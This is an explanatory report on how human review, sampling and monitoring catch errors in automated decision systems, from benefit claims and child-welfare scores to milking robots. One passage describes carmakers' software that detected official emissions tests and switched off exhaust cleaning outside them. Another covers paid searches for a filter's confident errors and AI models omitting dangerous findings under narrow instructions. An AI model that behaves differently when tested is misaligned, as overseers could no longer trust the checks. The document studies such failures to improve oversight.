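The calculation is the same as for a die, where a six has a 1/6 chance of appearing and so takes six rolls on average. If reviewers check 300 of 100,000 decisions and catch 70% of the errors they see, the chance of catching any given error (fs) is 0.0021, and the first catch takes about 476 errors on average. Half the time it comes within 330 errors, but one time in 20 it takes more than 1,400.

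The error rate does not appear in this formula. It affects only how long the 476 errors take to happen: about half a day if 1% of decisions are wrong, five days at 0.1% and seven weeks at 0.01%. A more accurate system therefore does less harm per day but just as much harm before reviewers catch the first error, and possibly more if they catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

Only a higher review share or a higher catch rate reduces the number. To reduce it to 48, the organisation would need ten reviewers instead of one, checking 3,000 decisions a day instead of 300. If the volume triples while the staff stays the same, f falls to 0.1% and the average rises to about 1,430. The formula covers only random review, but an angry customer or a sick cow may reveal a problem sooner. It also counts only up to the first catch, and the fault remains if the reviewer corrects that case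 without investigating the cause.

### When errors are concentrated in a small group

Errors can also be concentrated in one group of cases. Suppose a benefit system decides 99.5% of claims correctly. The other 0.5% come from people with income from abroad, and the system gets 20% of these wrong because of that income. Of 100,000 claims, 500 belong to this group and 100 of those are decided wrongly, so the overall error rate is still 0.1%.

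A simple random sample of 300 claims will include one or two foreign-income claims on average, and has a 19% chance of catching an error. Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of 4,280. Stratified sampling divides the claims into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. If the auditor puts foreign-income claims in their own stratum, each review there has a 14% chance of finding an error, so 20 reviews are enough for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

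The saving comes entirely from knowing which group to suspect. An auditor without any suspicion could divide the claims into 200 strata of 0.5% each and review 20 from each, but that would take 4,000 reviews, almost as many as simple random sampling, and would work only if one of the strata happened to coincide with the bad group. The data must also record foreign income, or nobody can form the stratum. Drawing from each stratum in proportion to its size doesn't help, because a sample of 300 would again include only one or two claims from the group.

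Proportional sampling is better suited to measuring the overall error rate. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of an AI model's answers to 8,000 exam questions, 80.5% of which were correct. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and estimated its accuracy from 200 checked answers. The typical error of the estimate was 4.6 percentage points when they checked equally many answers in each group, and 2.5 when they checked in proportion to group size. For a simple random sample of 200, the standard formula gives 2.8, which is slightly worse than proportional sampling but much better than checking equally many per group. The ideal allocation, which also gives more reviews to groups with more varied results, reduced the error to 2.4. But it requires knowing how varied each group's results are before the audit,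 which was possible here only because the researchers had all the correct answers.

A sample can also favor suspicious cases without excluding the rest. At Pinterest, a post's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from another program, and a small minimum ensures that low-scoring posts can still be picked. To keep the estimate unbiased, Pinterest then weights each post in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. With the same number of labels, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. But relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising the score to the fourth power made the confidence interval almost three times as wide as using it unchanged, because a few low-scoring posts with enormous weights dominated the result. And if the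 risk program gives an error a low score, this method makes reviewers less likely to see it.

It therefore makes sense to split the reviews between groups already under suspicion and a simple random sample, which can reveal other groups to suspect. If the first three errors in the random sample all involve foreign income, the auditor can make cases with foreign income the next stratum.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

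Sometimes an organisation only needs to know whether to let a batch of decisions through, not its error rate. Factories have long done this with acceptance sampling, in which an inspector tests n items from a batch and rejects the batch if more than c are defective. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, by the US standards institute NIST, the American military first used the method for bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet used it up, so the military couldn't test them all, but testing none risked failures in battle.

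An organisation could treat one day's 100,000 decisions as a batch, review 300 of them and reject the batch if reviewers catch more than three errors. This table shows how likely batches with different error rates are to pass.

| True error rate | Chance of passing, catch rate 70% | Chance of passing, perfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% | 93% |
| 1% | 84% | 65% |
| 2% | 39% | 15% |
| 3% | 12% | 2% |

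The plan's operating characteristic curve plots these chances. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes how to choose n and c. The producer names an error rate at which batches should nearly always pass, and the consumer names a higher rate at which they should nearly always fail. If these rates are 0.5% and 3%, this plan wrongly rejects 2% of batches at the lower rate and wrongly accepts 12% of batches at the higher rate. If reviewers caught every error, the plan would accept only 2% of batches at the higher rate, so a low catch rate mainly hurts the people affected by the decisions. In a sequential plan, the inspector decides after each item whether to accept the batch, reject it or continue. Sequential plans usually need fewer reviews but make the daily workload unpredictable.

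Acceptance sampling works best when the organisation can hold the batch back until the review is finished. It could do this with a night's worth of benefit letters, but not with a milking robot's decisions. When a batch is rejected, a factory commonly inspects every item and replaces the bad ones. A team that reviews 300 decisions a day cannot do that with 100,000, so it is more realistic to stop the system, or to undo the whole batch if possible.

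### Noticing that the error rate has changed

A system's accuracy can decline, and control charts are the traditional way to notice such drift. As NIST's *What are Control Charts?* explains, the operator plots a measurement over time and draws limits around its average, usually three standard deviations away. The operator then investigates any point outside the limits, as well as suspicious patterns inside them, such as 25 points in a row above the average followed by five below it.

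With an error rate of 1%, the team that reviews 300 decisions a day catches 2.1 errors on average. The standard deviation is roughly the square root of that average, so the upper limit, set three standard deviations above the average, is 6.4, and seven or more catches in a day set off the alarm. Chance alone would cause a false alarm about twice a year. If the error rate doubles, the alarm has a 13% chance of going off each day, so it takes seven or eight days on average to detect the change. By then the system has made about 15,000 errors, half of them because of the change.

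Pooling a week's reviews makes the measurement steadier, but the error rate would still have to more than double from one week to the next for this team to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Pinterest can detect a relative change of 6% in one policy area by comparing two seven-day averages, but this requires labelling 50,000 posts a day, which is practical because an AI does the labelling. Dobi and colleagues treat the formula behind such figures as a best case, because it assumes that one day's fluctuations are unrelated to the next day's. They also report that inconsistent labelling and changes in the mix of topics often cause more daily variation than sampling does, and a larger sample doesn't correct either problem.

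Daily counts work badly when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.1%, the same team catches nothing on four days out of five, so even a count of zero can't show that the system has improved. *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* also lists meaningless control limits and more frequent false alarms as problems, and proposes plotting the time between errors instead. The team could similarly plot the number of reviews between catches, which should average about 1,430. If several catches in a row each come after only a few hundred reviews, the error rate has probably risen. *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures* plotted a year of anaesthetic cases as compliance rates and as the number of cases between failures. Trends were visible only in the second chart.

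Surgical departments often use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, instead. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the formula, which compares how likely each result would be at the normal error rate and at a worse one. To detect a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%, the team would add 0.69 to a running score for every error caught and subtract 0.0007 for every review that finds nothing, without letting the score fall below zero. About 990 reviews that find nothing would cancel one error. A few errors close together push the score over a limit, even if no single day looks unusual. A lower limit gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. Reviewing more cases eases this trade-off, but monitoring several groups of people separately makes it worse, because each group then has fewer reviews. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for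 AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes the same four-way trade-off for medical AI.

### Many copies of one fault

People tend to make different mistakes, but software can repeat the same one thousands of times. This repetition doesn't affect sampling, since a random draw is just as likely to hit one of 100 identical errors as one of 100 different ones. However, the formula for n reviews assumes that misses are independent, so that a reviewer who overlooks one error still has a 70% chance of catching the next. If all the errors are copies of one fault that the reviewer does not understand, the reviewer will probably miss them all.

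In the extreme case, reviewers always recognise 70% of the kinds of fault and never recognise the other 30%. The average catch rate is still 70%. But if one fault causes all the errors, 4,280 reviews have a 69% chance of catching it instead of 95%, and more reviews cannot raise that chance above 70%. Adding a second reviewer with different training may then improve the chance more than thousands of extra reviews by the first.

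Faults also begin at a particular moment, often with a software update. Thirty days of reviews that find no errors are evidence about the average error rate over that period, but only the latest 300 reviews are evidence about an update installed yesterday. Similarly, if reviewers save time by taking 300 consecutive decisions from one office, those decisions may all depend on the same setting, and the sample may contain little more information than a single case.

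One advantage of repetition is that a single catch can lead to the repair of every copy. The result 1/(fs) applies to each fault separately. If a system has one fault, it makes 476 errors on average before the first catch, and a good investigation could then end the problem. If it has twenty faults, each causes 476 errors on average before its first catch, or about 9,500 in total.

### What a sample cannot rule out

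Checking a sample of decisions reveals much more about the overall error rate if the sample is chosen at random. Choi and colleagues calculate that if perfect reviewers check 300 of 100,000 decisions and find them all correct, those results alone allow an error rate anywhere from 0% to 99.7%, because the other 99,700 could all be wrong. If the 300 were chosen at random, the rule of three makes a rate above 1% implausible. The rule does not apply if the system's operator picked them or if the reviewers chose the easy ones.

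Even a proper sample cannot show that a particular error never happens. Inspection guidance from the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) explains that sampling for pests can only show, with a known confidence, that an infestation is below some level, and never that the pest is absent. In a high-volume system, an error rate below that level can still do a lot of harm. Suppose reviewers who catch 70% of errors check 4,280 decisions and find no severe errors, such as a benefit wrongly stopped. The upper limit on the severe error rate is then 0.1%, which could still mean 100 severe errors a day in a system that makes 100,000 decisions a day.

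Suppose a severe error occurs once in ten million decisions. A system that makes 100,000 decisions a day would make this error about every 100 days. A random audit with the same catch rate would need about 43 million reviews to have a 95% chance of catching it, which would take 390 years at 300 reviews a day. To find such an error sooner, reviewers have to suspect it and look for it directly, for example by giving the system invented cases that might cause it.

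## When can people notice what a system is blind to?

If a machine in a packing house photographs every apple and removes those with damaged skin, it will accept, with full confidence, apples that are rotten at the core but look perfect from outside. A reviewer who checks the same photographs will accept them too, however many photographs they check. More time or better training won't help, because nothing in the photographs distinguishes a rotten core from a sound one. But if 6% of the accepted apples are rotten inside, someone who cuts open 50 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one rotten apple.

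Five conditions make the knife work:

- **The case reaches a person.** Somebody takes apples from the accepted pile, not just from those the machine marked as doubtful.
- **The person has evidence the system lacked.** The cut exposes the core, which the camera never photographed.
- **There is a standard of correctness.** Everyone agrees that a brown, soft core is bad.
- **Outcomes come back in time.** The result is known before the lorry leaves. A supermarket's complaint two weeks later would come too late for this batch and for two weeks of others.
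- **Someone can act on the pattern.** The person with the knife can only throw away apples. A manager can hold back the batch, or stop buying from the orchard that the rotten ones came from.

Failing one of them is often enough to keep a blind spot hidden, and real systems differ in which one they fail.

### Errors made with confidence

Flags based on a model's uncertainty miss its confident errors, which researchers call unknown unknowns. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes, as an example, a system that asks a person whether a photo shows a cat only if the model is uncertain.

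*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes how such errors can arise. If all the dogs in a model's training pictures are black and all the cats are white or brown, the model may learn to tell them apart by colour alone. It will then confidently label a white dog as a cat. Unlike in the rotten apple example, anyone who sees the picture can spot the error, so the only difficulty is getting the picture to a person.

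A random audit would eventually reveal what a system is blind to, but it would be slow. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, consider a filter that keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any. If the filter judges 95% of both hateful and harmless pages correctly, a reviewer has to inspect about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it missed, and will also find about 1,000 false alarms.

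Attenberg and his co-authors therefore paid people to look for the filter's failures. Workers recruited online submitted web addresses they expected the filter to misjudge, and earned up to 50 cents for each real error. The more confident the filter had been, the more they earned. The design took several attempts. At first, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the filter had wrongly blocked, which were easier to find, so the researchers made finding missed hate speech a separate task.

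In the final version, the filter had misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted. Reviewers who checked a random sample spread evenly over the filter's confidence levels found errors in 9%. For a second filter, which detected adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the filter had been 100% confident that the page was harmless, whereas most errors in the random sample were borderline cases. The 27% does not measure how often the filter is wrong in normal use, because the workers chose pages they expected it to misjudge.

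Later projects developed the idea. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a method that derives simple rules to approximate a model's confident predictions, then shows workers a rule and challenges them to contradict it. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public contest that rewarded participants for finding pictures that leading models misclassified.

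Lakkaraju and her co-authors automated part of the search instead. Their program groups cases that have similar features and confidence scores, and a person checks one case from each group. The program then selects more cases from the groups where errors turned up, and occasionally some from the others. They tested it on photos of cats and dogs, using a model trained on black dogs and on cats of other colors. The program concentrated on white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and selected few white cats. It did better than selecting cases at random or picking those with the lowest confidence.

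The method depends on what the data record. If the packing house notes which orchard each apple came from, and the rot comes from one orchard, the program can find the pattern. If nothing in the data is related to the rot, no method can do better than blind search, as Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge. Blind search can still find rotten apples if the checker can cut them open. In their experiments the checker could always find the right answer, because the answers came from the photos' true labels.

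### Evidence the system lacked

People can know more than a system in two ways. They may understand the same input better, as with the white dog, or they may have information that the input doesn't contain. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied what happened when a county's software went wrong and its staff had information that the software lacked.

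In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scores calls from 1 to 20. The tool uses government records to predict how likely the children are to enter care or to be the subject of another call. Staff decide whether to "screen in" a call, which means sending somebody to investigate. When the predicted risk of care is 18 or higher, the tool marks the call as a mandatory screen-in, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise. A software fault turned some inputs into zeros, so the tool sometimes showed the wrong score. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far off.

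Staff often decided as if they had seen the correct score. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. They were less successful when the displayed score was too high. They screened in 66% of all calls marked mandatory and 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake.

The staff had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which still held the inputs that the tool had lost. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether later recruits would do as well. If the county had let the tool decide alone, nobody would have compared the score with the call.

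But the staff apparently corrected one call after another without discovering the fault. The tool showed them a score but not the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and her co-authors suggest that showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, though it might also have led staff to stop opening the records.

An organisation doesn't have to wait for a fault to find out whether its reviewers know anything the system doesn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a statistical test and applied it to emergency doctors, who decide whether to admit patients with bleeding in the gut. A standard risk score for these patients uses nine facts, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. It ignores whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can simply ask. The test has four steps:

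1. Pair up patients whose nine facts are identical, or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' decisions on the two patients. Then count the wrong decisions in the whole set.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Compare the results with the doctors' real decisions. If the doctors used nothing beyond the nine facts, their real decisions should be no better than the shuffled ones.

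A swap changes the number of errors only if the doctors admitted just one patient in the pair and just one turned out to need hospital care. Among 1,000 pairs with identical facts, 44 met both conditions, and in 42 of those the doctors had admitted the one who needed care. Chance would almost never produce this result, so the doctors knew something that was not in the nine facts.

Yet the doctors were less accurate than the score. They admitted 86% of the 3,617 patients and made the right decision in 55% of cases. A rule that admits everyone with a score above 1 would have been right in 60% of cases, though it would have missed 2% of the patients who needed care, while the doctors missed 1%. Reviewers can therefore be less accurate than a system on average and still catch errors that it cannot. An organisation that compares only average accuracy might dismiss the people who could find the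 system's blind spots.

The hospital result is weakened because urgent treatment during the stay counted as proof that a patient had needed admission, and only admitted patients could receive it. The doctors' decisions may therefore have helped produce the outcomes that seemed to confirm them. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is small, because a different specialist usually decides on the treatment and the records show which discharged patients came back. The test also needs many cases with nearly identical inputs, so it suits a score with nine inputs better than photographs or long case files.

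In reply, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) point out in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that extra knowledge is useful in a single case only if it changes the decision. Suppose a model puts the chance of a disease at 10% and a radiologist's reading raises it to 40%. If doctors treat patients above 50%, the reading changes nothing. If missing the disease is five times as bad as a false alarm, they should treat patients above 17%, and the reading changes the decision.

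Shah and colleagues compared five radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays with a model's predictions, and looked at the 10% of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most. When a false alarm was treated as equally as bad as a miss, the radiologist's reading did not change the best decision in 11% of these cases. When a false alarm was treated as five times as bad, the reading did not change it in 97%. A hospital that sends radiologists the cases where they are likely to disagree with the model could therefore waste most of their time. However, this calculation counts only a review's effect on the patient concerned. If most of the disagreements came from one X-ray machine, they could reveal a fault in that machine even if none of them changed a decision.

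### What a narrow question leaves out

Reviewers who see only an AI's report on a case have no independent evidence to check it against. To test what such reports omit, Shin (2026) wrote 64 radiology descriptions for *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*. Each mentioned a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding, such as air trapped in the chest that was collapsing a lung. Four AI models almost always reported the life-threatening finding when asked for all significant findings, but often omitted it when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

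| Model | Reported the dangerous finding in a nodule work-up |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

Shin calls the difference between the two instructions the inattentional gap. The gap was not reliably smaller in stronger models. On a smaller set of descriptions, GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding in a nodule report, although only nine of its answers could be used for that comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it at most 9% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 at least 83% of the time. The companies have since released newer models. Because the gap depended more on the company than on the model's size, only a new test would show how those models behave.

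The models were, in fairness, following instructions, but Shin replies that people's omissions arise in the same way. In one experiment, 83% of radiologists searching lung scans for nodules failed to report a gorilla that researchers had inserted. In another, eleven of twelve eye specialists missed signs of iron poisoning when asked whether the patient had a melanoma. The reason for an omission makes little difference to oversight, because a doctor who reads a competent report on a nodule sees no sign that anything is missing, and the model has no uncertainty to flag when it has answered the question correctly.

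The remedy is to ask a broader question about the original material. Shin gave a second model the original description and the first model's report, and asked it to identify critical omissions. It identified the dangerous finding in all 24 test cases, and raised a false alert in 3 of 24 descriptions that contained no second danger. The descriptions were invented and AI models judged the answers, so the results on real scans could be worse. The second model succeeded only because the description mentioned the danger. If the description had left it out, both models would have been in the same position as the reviewer with the apple photographs.

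### What counts as an error

People can check whether the machine was wrong by cutting the apple open. Many automated decisions have no such test, especially if they depend on a forecast. If a model gives a family a 10% risk, whether a child in that family comes to harm doesn't settle whether the forecast was right. People can find an error only by checking a large group, where about 100 of every 1,000 families given a 10% risk should have the predicted outcome. The Allegheny study avoided this problem by comparing the score the tool displayed with the score it should have shown. This comparison can show whether staff noticed the effects of the fault, but not whether they were right about the children.

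Organisations often use a proxy, a recorded event that stands in for what they want to know. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) lists a new arrest and a failure to appear in court as common proxies for bail decisions. A proxy can share the system's blind spot. If police make more arrests in one district for the same behaviour, a system that predicts more crime there will look accurate to a reviewer who checks it against arrest records.

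More records of the same kind don't reveal what a system is blind to. A difference between groups in the records could be real, or it could come from the way people recorded it. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls such biases "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data". Finding them may take a dedicated study. For example, a hospital could give every patient in a sample the same thorough examination, whatever their records say.

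A clear standard also needs an unpredictable check. European regulators had exact limits for diesel exhaust, but they tested cars in a single laboratory procedure. Carmakers wrote software that detected the test and switched off the exhaust cleaning outside it, a practice that lasted more than ten years and involved millions of cars (Biewer, Baum et al., 2023). Biewer and colleagues propose varying the official test slightly, since the emissions of a car without such software should then change only slightly.

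### Outcomes nobody observes

People find out about some errors without looking for them. Attenberg and his co-authors give the example of card fraud, which the customer eventually reports to the bank. But if a filter passes a page with hate speech, its operator usually never finds out.

Often the decision determines whether anyone will learn the outcome. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) explains it with a case from consulting for a small-loans company that wanted to know whether an AI would make better decisions than its loan officers. The company's records showed whether the borrower repaid when the officers had approved a loan the AI would have refused, but there was no loan to check when the officers had refused someone the AI would have approved.

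Suppose the AI would approve 600 applicants. The officers lent to 500 of them, of whom 25 defaulted. The records don't show how many of the other 100 would have repaid, so the AI's default rate could be anywhere from 4%, if all of them would have, to 21%, if none would have.

A system that decides alone creates the same gap. If it wrongly approves someone, the borrower defaults and the lender notices, but a wrongful refusal produces nothing the lender could record. D'Amour notes that the observable errors mostly hurt the lender, while the unobservable ones mostly hurt the applicant. The lender therefore has better data on the errors that hurt it and a stronger motive to correct them.

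The same problem occurs outside lending. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, hiring, content moderation and wildlife protection. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) explains that outcomes at child-welfare hotlines are known only for calls that staff screen in. In Allegheny County, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated calls whose displayed score was 11 to 15 but whose correct score was higher. They did so for 15% of the other investigated calls in that displayed range. This suggests that staff had chosen well which calls to investigate, but the figures do not cover the children in the calls they screened out.

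Missing outcomes can change which model looks best. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) examined applications to the online lender LendingClub in 2012. Repayment was known for 53,367 loans out of 390,644 applications. Another 180,903 applicants had credit scores below the lender's minimum, and none of them received a loan. Mansouri ranked three default-prediction models by the average size of their errors in the worst 5% of cases. The model that did best on actual borrowers did worst when the comparison covered all applicants. The second ranking is uncertain because it assumes that patterns among borrowers also hold for people unlike any borrower, but it is still a good reason not to trust the first.

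Waiting for more loans of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. In one of Mansouri's simulations, the range of possible values for such a risk, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.61 wide with 1,000 records and 0.15 wide with 100,000. Even unlimited records would have left a range 0.09 wide, and that assumes the hidden cases do not differ too much from the visible ones.

Recovering some of the missing outcomes helps. Mansouri hid some known loan outcomes and then revealed about 16% of them. Revealing a random 16% removed 16% of the remaining ambiguity, while revealing the most informative 16% removed 61%. A hospital could use this method for patients who went elsewhere for treatment, since somebody has a record of their outcomes.

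A lender cannot observe whether a loan it refused would have been repaid. Lenders sometimes estimate how refused applicants would have behaved from borrowers who resemble them, but *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) reports that an earlier test by Crook and Banasik found the necessary assumption to hold only under narrow conditions. The estimate is even harder if the person who made the decision knew something that the records omit, a difficulty that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses for judges. The lender could find out directly by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, but it would lose money when those borrowers defaulted. In bail or child protection, the harm would fall on other people, and few authorities would accept that.

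Even when people do learn the outcome of a decision, they may learn it late. The hospitals in the bleeding study needed 30 days to learn whether a discharged patient would return. In that time, a system that makes 100,000 decisions a day makes three million more. The wait can be longer for loans, since a borrower with a three-year loan can default in the final month.

### Patterns no single case shows

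Even a reviewer who has all the facts of a case may be unable to detect discrimination. Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 50% of equally qualified women. A fair system might also have refused any particular woman the lender refused, so a reviewer can't tell from her file whether the lender discriminated. But if the figures come from 500 men and 500 women, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 500 times. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat fairness between groups as something to monitor across many decisions over days or weeks.

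The comparison may require data that the system never used. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, a 2025 study of 125,345 loan applicants, had no record of their race or gender, so it used estimated probabilities instead. A lender that deletes such information to keep its system fair also makes the system's fairness harder to check.

Missing outcomes also make groups harder to compare. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure the difference between groups only among accepted people, because this leaves out everyone the system wrongly refused. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing credit algorithms on approved applicants gave a false picture of both their accuracy and their fairness.

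An organisation cannot detect some patterns even if it examines all its own decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found that people who applied for several jobs were considerably more likely than by chance to get the same result from every hiring model. Each employer sees one rejection, and people can notice that the same applicant is being rejected everywhere only by pooling data across employers.

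Software can bring some of these comparisons to a reviewer's attention. Biewer and colleagues imagine a university employee who has to check an automated admissions score for unfairness, one applicant at a time. They propose a monitor that flags similar applicants whose scores differ too much, so that the employee can investigate. The university first has to define how to measure similarity and how much scores may differ for a given degree of it. The monitor uses only the data behind the admissions score, so if a test score in that data is biased, two equally able applicants will not look similar and the monitor will not compare them.

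Noticing a pattern helps only if somebody can change the system. The hotline staff could override a score but could not repair the faulty database query behind it. Their overrides might still have exposed the fault if somebody had collected them. Staff investigated around 30% of the calls with the lowest displayed scores, and an analyst who asked why might have found the zeros.

### Do the people affected notice first?

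It may be more realistic to expect outsiders to find an organisation's errors than to expect the organisation to find them itself. A customer sees a payment she didn't make, and a benefit claimant knows what he earned. Their cases reach them automatically, and they have evidence that the system lacks. Advertisers also sometimes find their advertisements next to hate speech that a filter missed.

This is a strong argument for making it easy to report errors and appeal decisions, but affected people notice and report only some kinds of error. A person who receives a loan by mistake has little reason to complain. A refused applicant may not know what data the lender used or how it treated similar applicants, and a young child at risk cannot report that the hotline screened out the call. Many people also notice an error only after it has harmed them, as the supermarket's customers do when they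 bite into the apple.

Complaints are therefore poor evidence of how common errors are, but an auditor can use them to identify a group to sample separately, including the people in it who never complained.

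## Do farmers catch the mistakes of milking robots and weed sprayers?

The farmer is usually the only person who can find the mistakes of a milking robot or a weed sprayer, because nobody appeals against the machine's decisions. Finding them is hard because robots flag so many cows as suspect that farmers may check only a few, while sprayers don't alert farmers to the weeds they miss.

### How a milking robot makes its list

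The measurement robots use most is the milk's electrical conductivity. An infection makes the blood vessels in the udder leakier, which changes the salts in the milk and makes it conduct electricity better. But conductivity also varies with the milk's temperature, its fat content and the stage of lactation, so robots often compare a cow's reading with her other readings.

Bausewein and colleagues describe how the details differ by manufacturer. GEA's software lists a cow if the average conductivity of two quarters of her udder differs by 30% or more over her last four milkings. Lemmer-Fullwood's compares each quarter with its own average over the past ten days. DeLaval's combines conductivity, blood in the milk and the time since the last milking into a score from 1 to 6, and the company advises farmers to check any cow scoring 1.4 or more. Lely's also uses sudden drops in yield, milk temperature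 and cell count.

None of the four companies defined clinical mastitis, the form of the disease with visible changes in the milk or udder. A cow on their lists may have subclinical mastitis, which shows up only in tests such as the cell count. The farmer has to go to the cow and look at her milk to find out.

Most of these visits turn up no clinical mastitis. Bausewein and colleagues had technicians examine every milking cow on the farms they studied, flagged or not, and 3.4% of the 7,096 cows in the analysis had clinical mastitis. At that rate, a robot that milks 60 cows has about two sick cows at a time. If it performs like Lely's in that study, with a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 86%, it will flag on average 1.6 of the two sick cows and eight of the 58 others, so about one alert in six will be correct. The same calculation gives one in six for DeLaval, one in nine for GEA and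 one in four for Lemmer-Fullwood.

Under the international standard, milking robots should have a specificity above 99%. A robot that met this standard and still caught 78% of cases would wrongly flag less than one cow instead of eight, and nearly three in four of its alerts would be correct. Farmers can't achieve both by raising the threshold. When the researchers applied a stricter DeLaval threshold, specificity rose markedly but sensitivity fell drastically.

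Some false alarms may still point to disease, since a flagged cow with normal milk may have subclinical mastitis or produce abnormal milk the next day. Robots are also not far behind people at finding sick cows, since milkers in a conventional parlour notice only about 80% of clinical cases, by one estimate that Bausewein and colleagues cite. But a milker who notices flakes in the milk has already confirmed the case, whereas somebody still has to confirm a robot's alert.

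A robot also takes no readings from a cow that is too ill to walk to it. The software can list her as overdue for milking, but she may appear on the list too late. Bausewein and colleagues advise farmers to keep checking on their cows in the barn several times a day.

### How many alerts do farmers check?

Farmers catch hardly any of their milking robots' mistakes, according to a small Dutch study described by Hogeveen (2013) in *Mastitis detection on farms with an AMS*. Klaske Buma, a veterinary student supervised mostly by Ruurd Jorritsma, carried out the study on seven farms with Lely robots around one village in the north of the Netherlands. The researchers visited each farm five times. On each visit, they asked the farmer about that day's alerts, then examined the milk of every cow on the alert list.

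| | Alerts | Of which clinical mastitis |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer had checked the alert | 15 | 10 |
| Farmer had not checked it | 406 | 29 |
| Total | 421 | 39 |

The farmers had found 10 of the 39 clinical cases (26%) on their own lists. They were good at choosing which alerts to check, since 15 alerts picked at random would have included only one or two clinical cases. They checked a cow if her yield had changed alarmingly, if a milking had failed, or if her milk's conductivity was high and there were flakes or clots on the robot's milk filter.

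Farmers mostly skipped alerts because the filter was clean, the yield was steady, the cow kept appearing on the list, or they lacked time. Only 5% of repeated alerts were clinical cases, compared with 13% of new ones, but the repeats still included nine of the 39 cases.

Of the alerts that farmers skipped, one in 14 was a clinical case. To find all of these cases, each farmer would have had to check about 12 cows a day. This differs from the low-prevalence effect because the farmers never went to look, which is understandable given such poor odds.

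Hogeveen was unsure how much harm the missed cases did. Some cows may have recovered without treatment, and farmers may have found others a few days later, when they were just as likely to be cured. The abnormal milk should not have gone into the tank, but Hogeveen pointed out that many people who milk by hand squirt out the first flakes and deliver the rest.

The study cannot show how many sick cows the farmers overlooked in total, because nobody examined the cows that had no alert. If those robots missed 22% of clinical cases, as Lely's did in Bavaria, the farmers found about one case in five through the list. This is a rough guess, because it combines data from two countries and from robots of different years.

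In a later survey, Bavarian farmers described their own checking more favourably. Bausewein, Mansfeld and colleagues contacted 108 farmers for *Survey on dairy farmers' management practices* (2023) and received complete answers from 47. Of these, 68% said they checked the list twice a day, and 27% once a day or less. They spent a median of five minutes a day on it. If the list has about ten cows, that is half a minute for each, enough to read the figures but not to visit the cow. When asked how soon they checked a flagged cow in the barn, 23% said within 12 hours, which was the most common answer.

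In the same survey, 44% of farmers found the number of false alarms too high, yet 68% were very satisfied with how the robot detected mastitis. Their satisfaction is weak evidence that the robot is accurate, because farmers never find out about missed cases that clear up on their own. The farmers who did not reply may also be the ones who check least.

Much of this evidence is old. The Dutch figures date from 2013 or earlier, and the technicians examined the Bavarian cows in 2019 and 2020. Robots sold today may be more accurate, and farmers may use them differently.

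### Does AI improve the alerts?

*Performance of a Sensor-Based Health Monitoring System* (Pries, Nankemann and colleagues, 2026) tested mastitis alerts from smaXtec, a company whose sensor sits in the cow's stomach and measures temperature, movement and rumination. AI software alerts the farmer when it detects a departure from the cow's normal pattern. Eight of the nine German farms in the study milked conventionally, so this was not a test of milking robots, but it shows what farmers do with a machine's warning.

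The researchers collected 102 alerts during 2025. In 21 cases the cow had clinical mastitis when farm staff examined her, and in another 19 she developed it within four days, so 39% of the alerts were right. The researchers had assumed 80% when they planned the study. The alerts were most useful in severe cases. In five of the eight, the alert came before the farmer could make the diagnosis.

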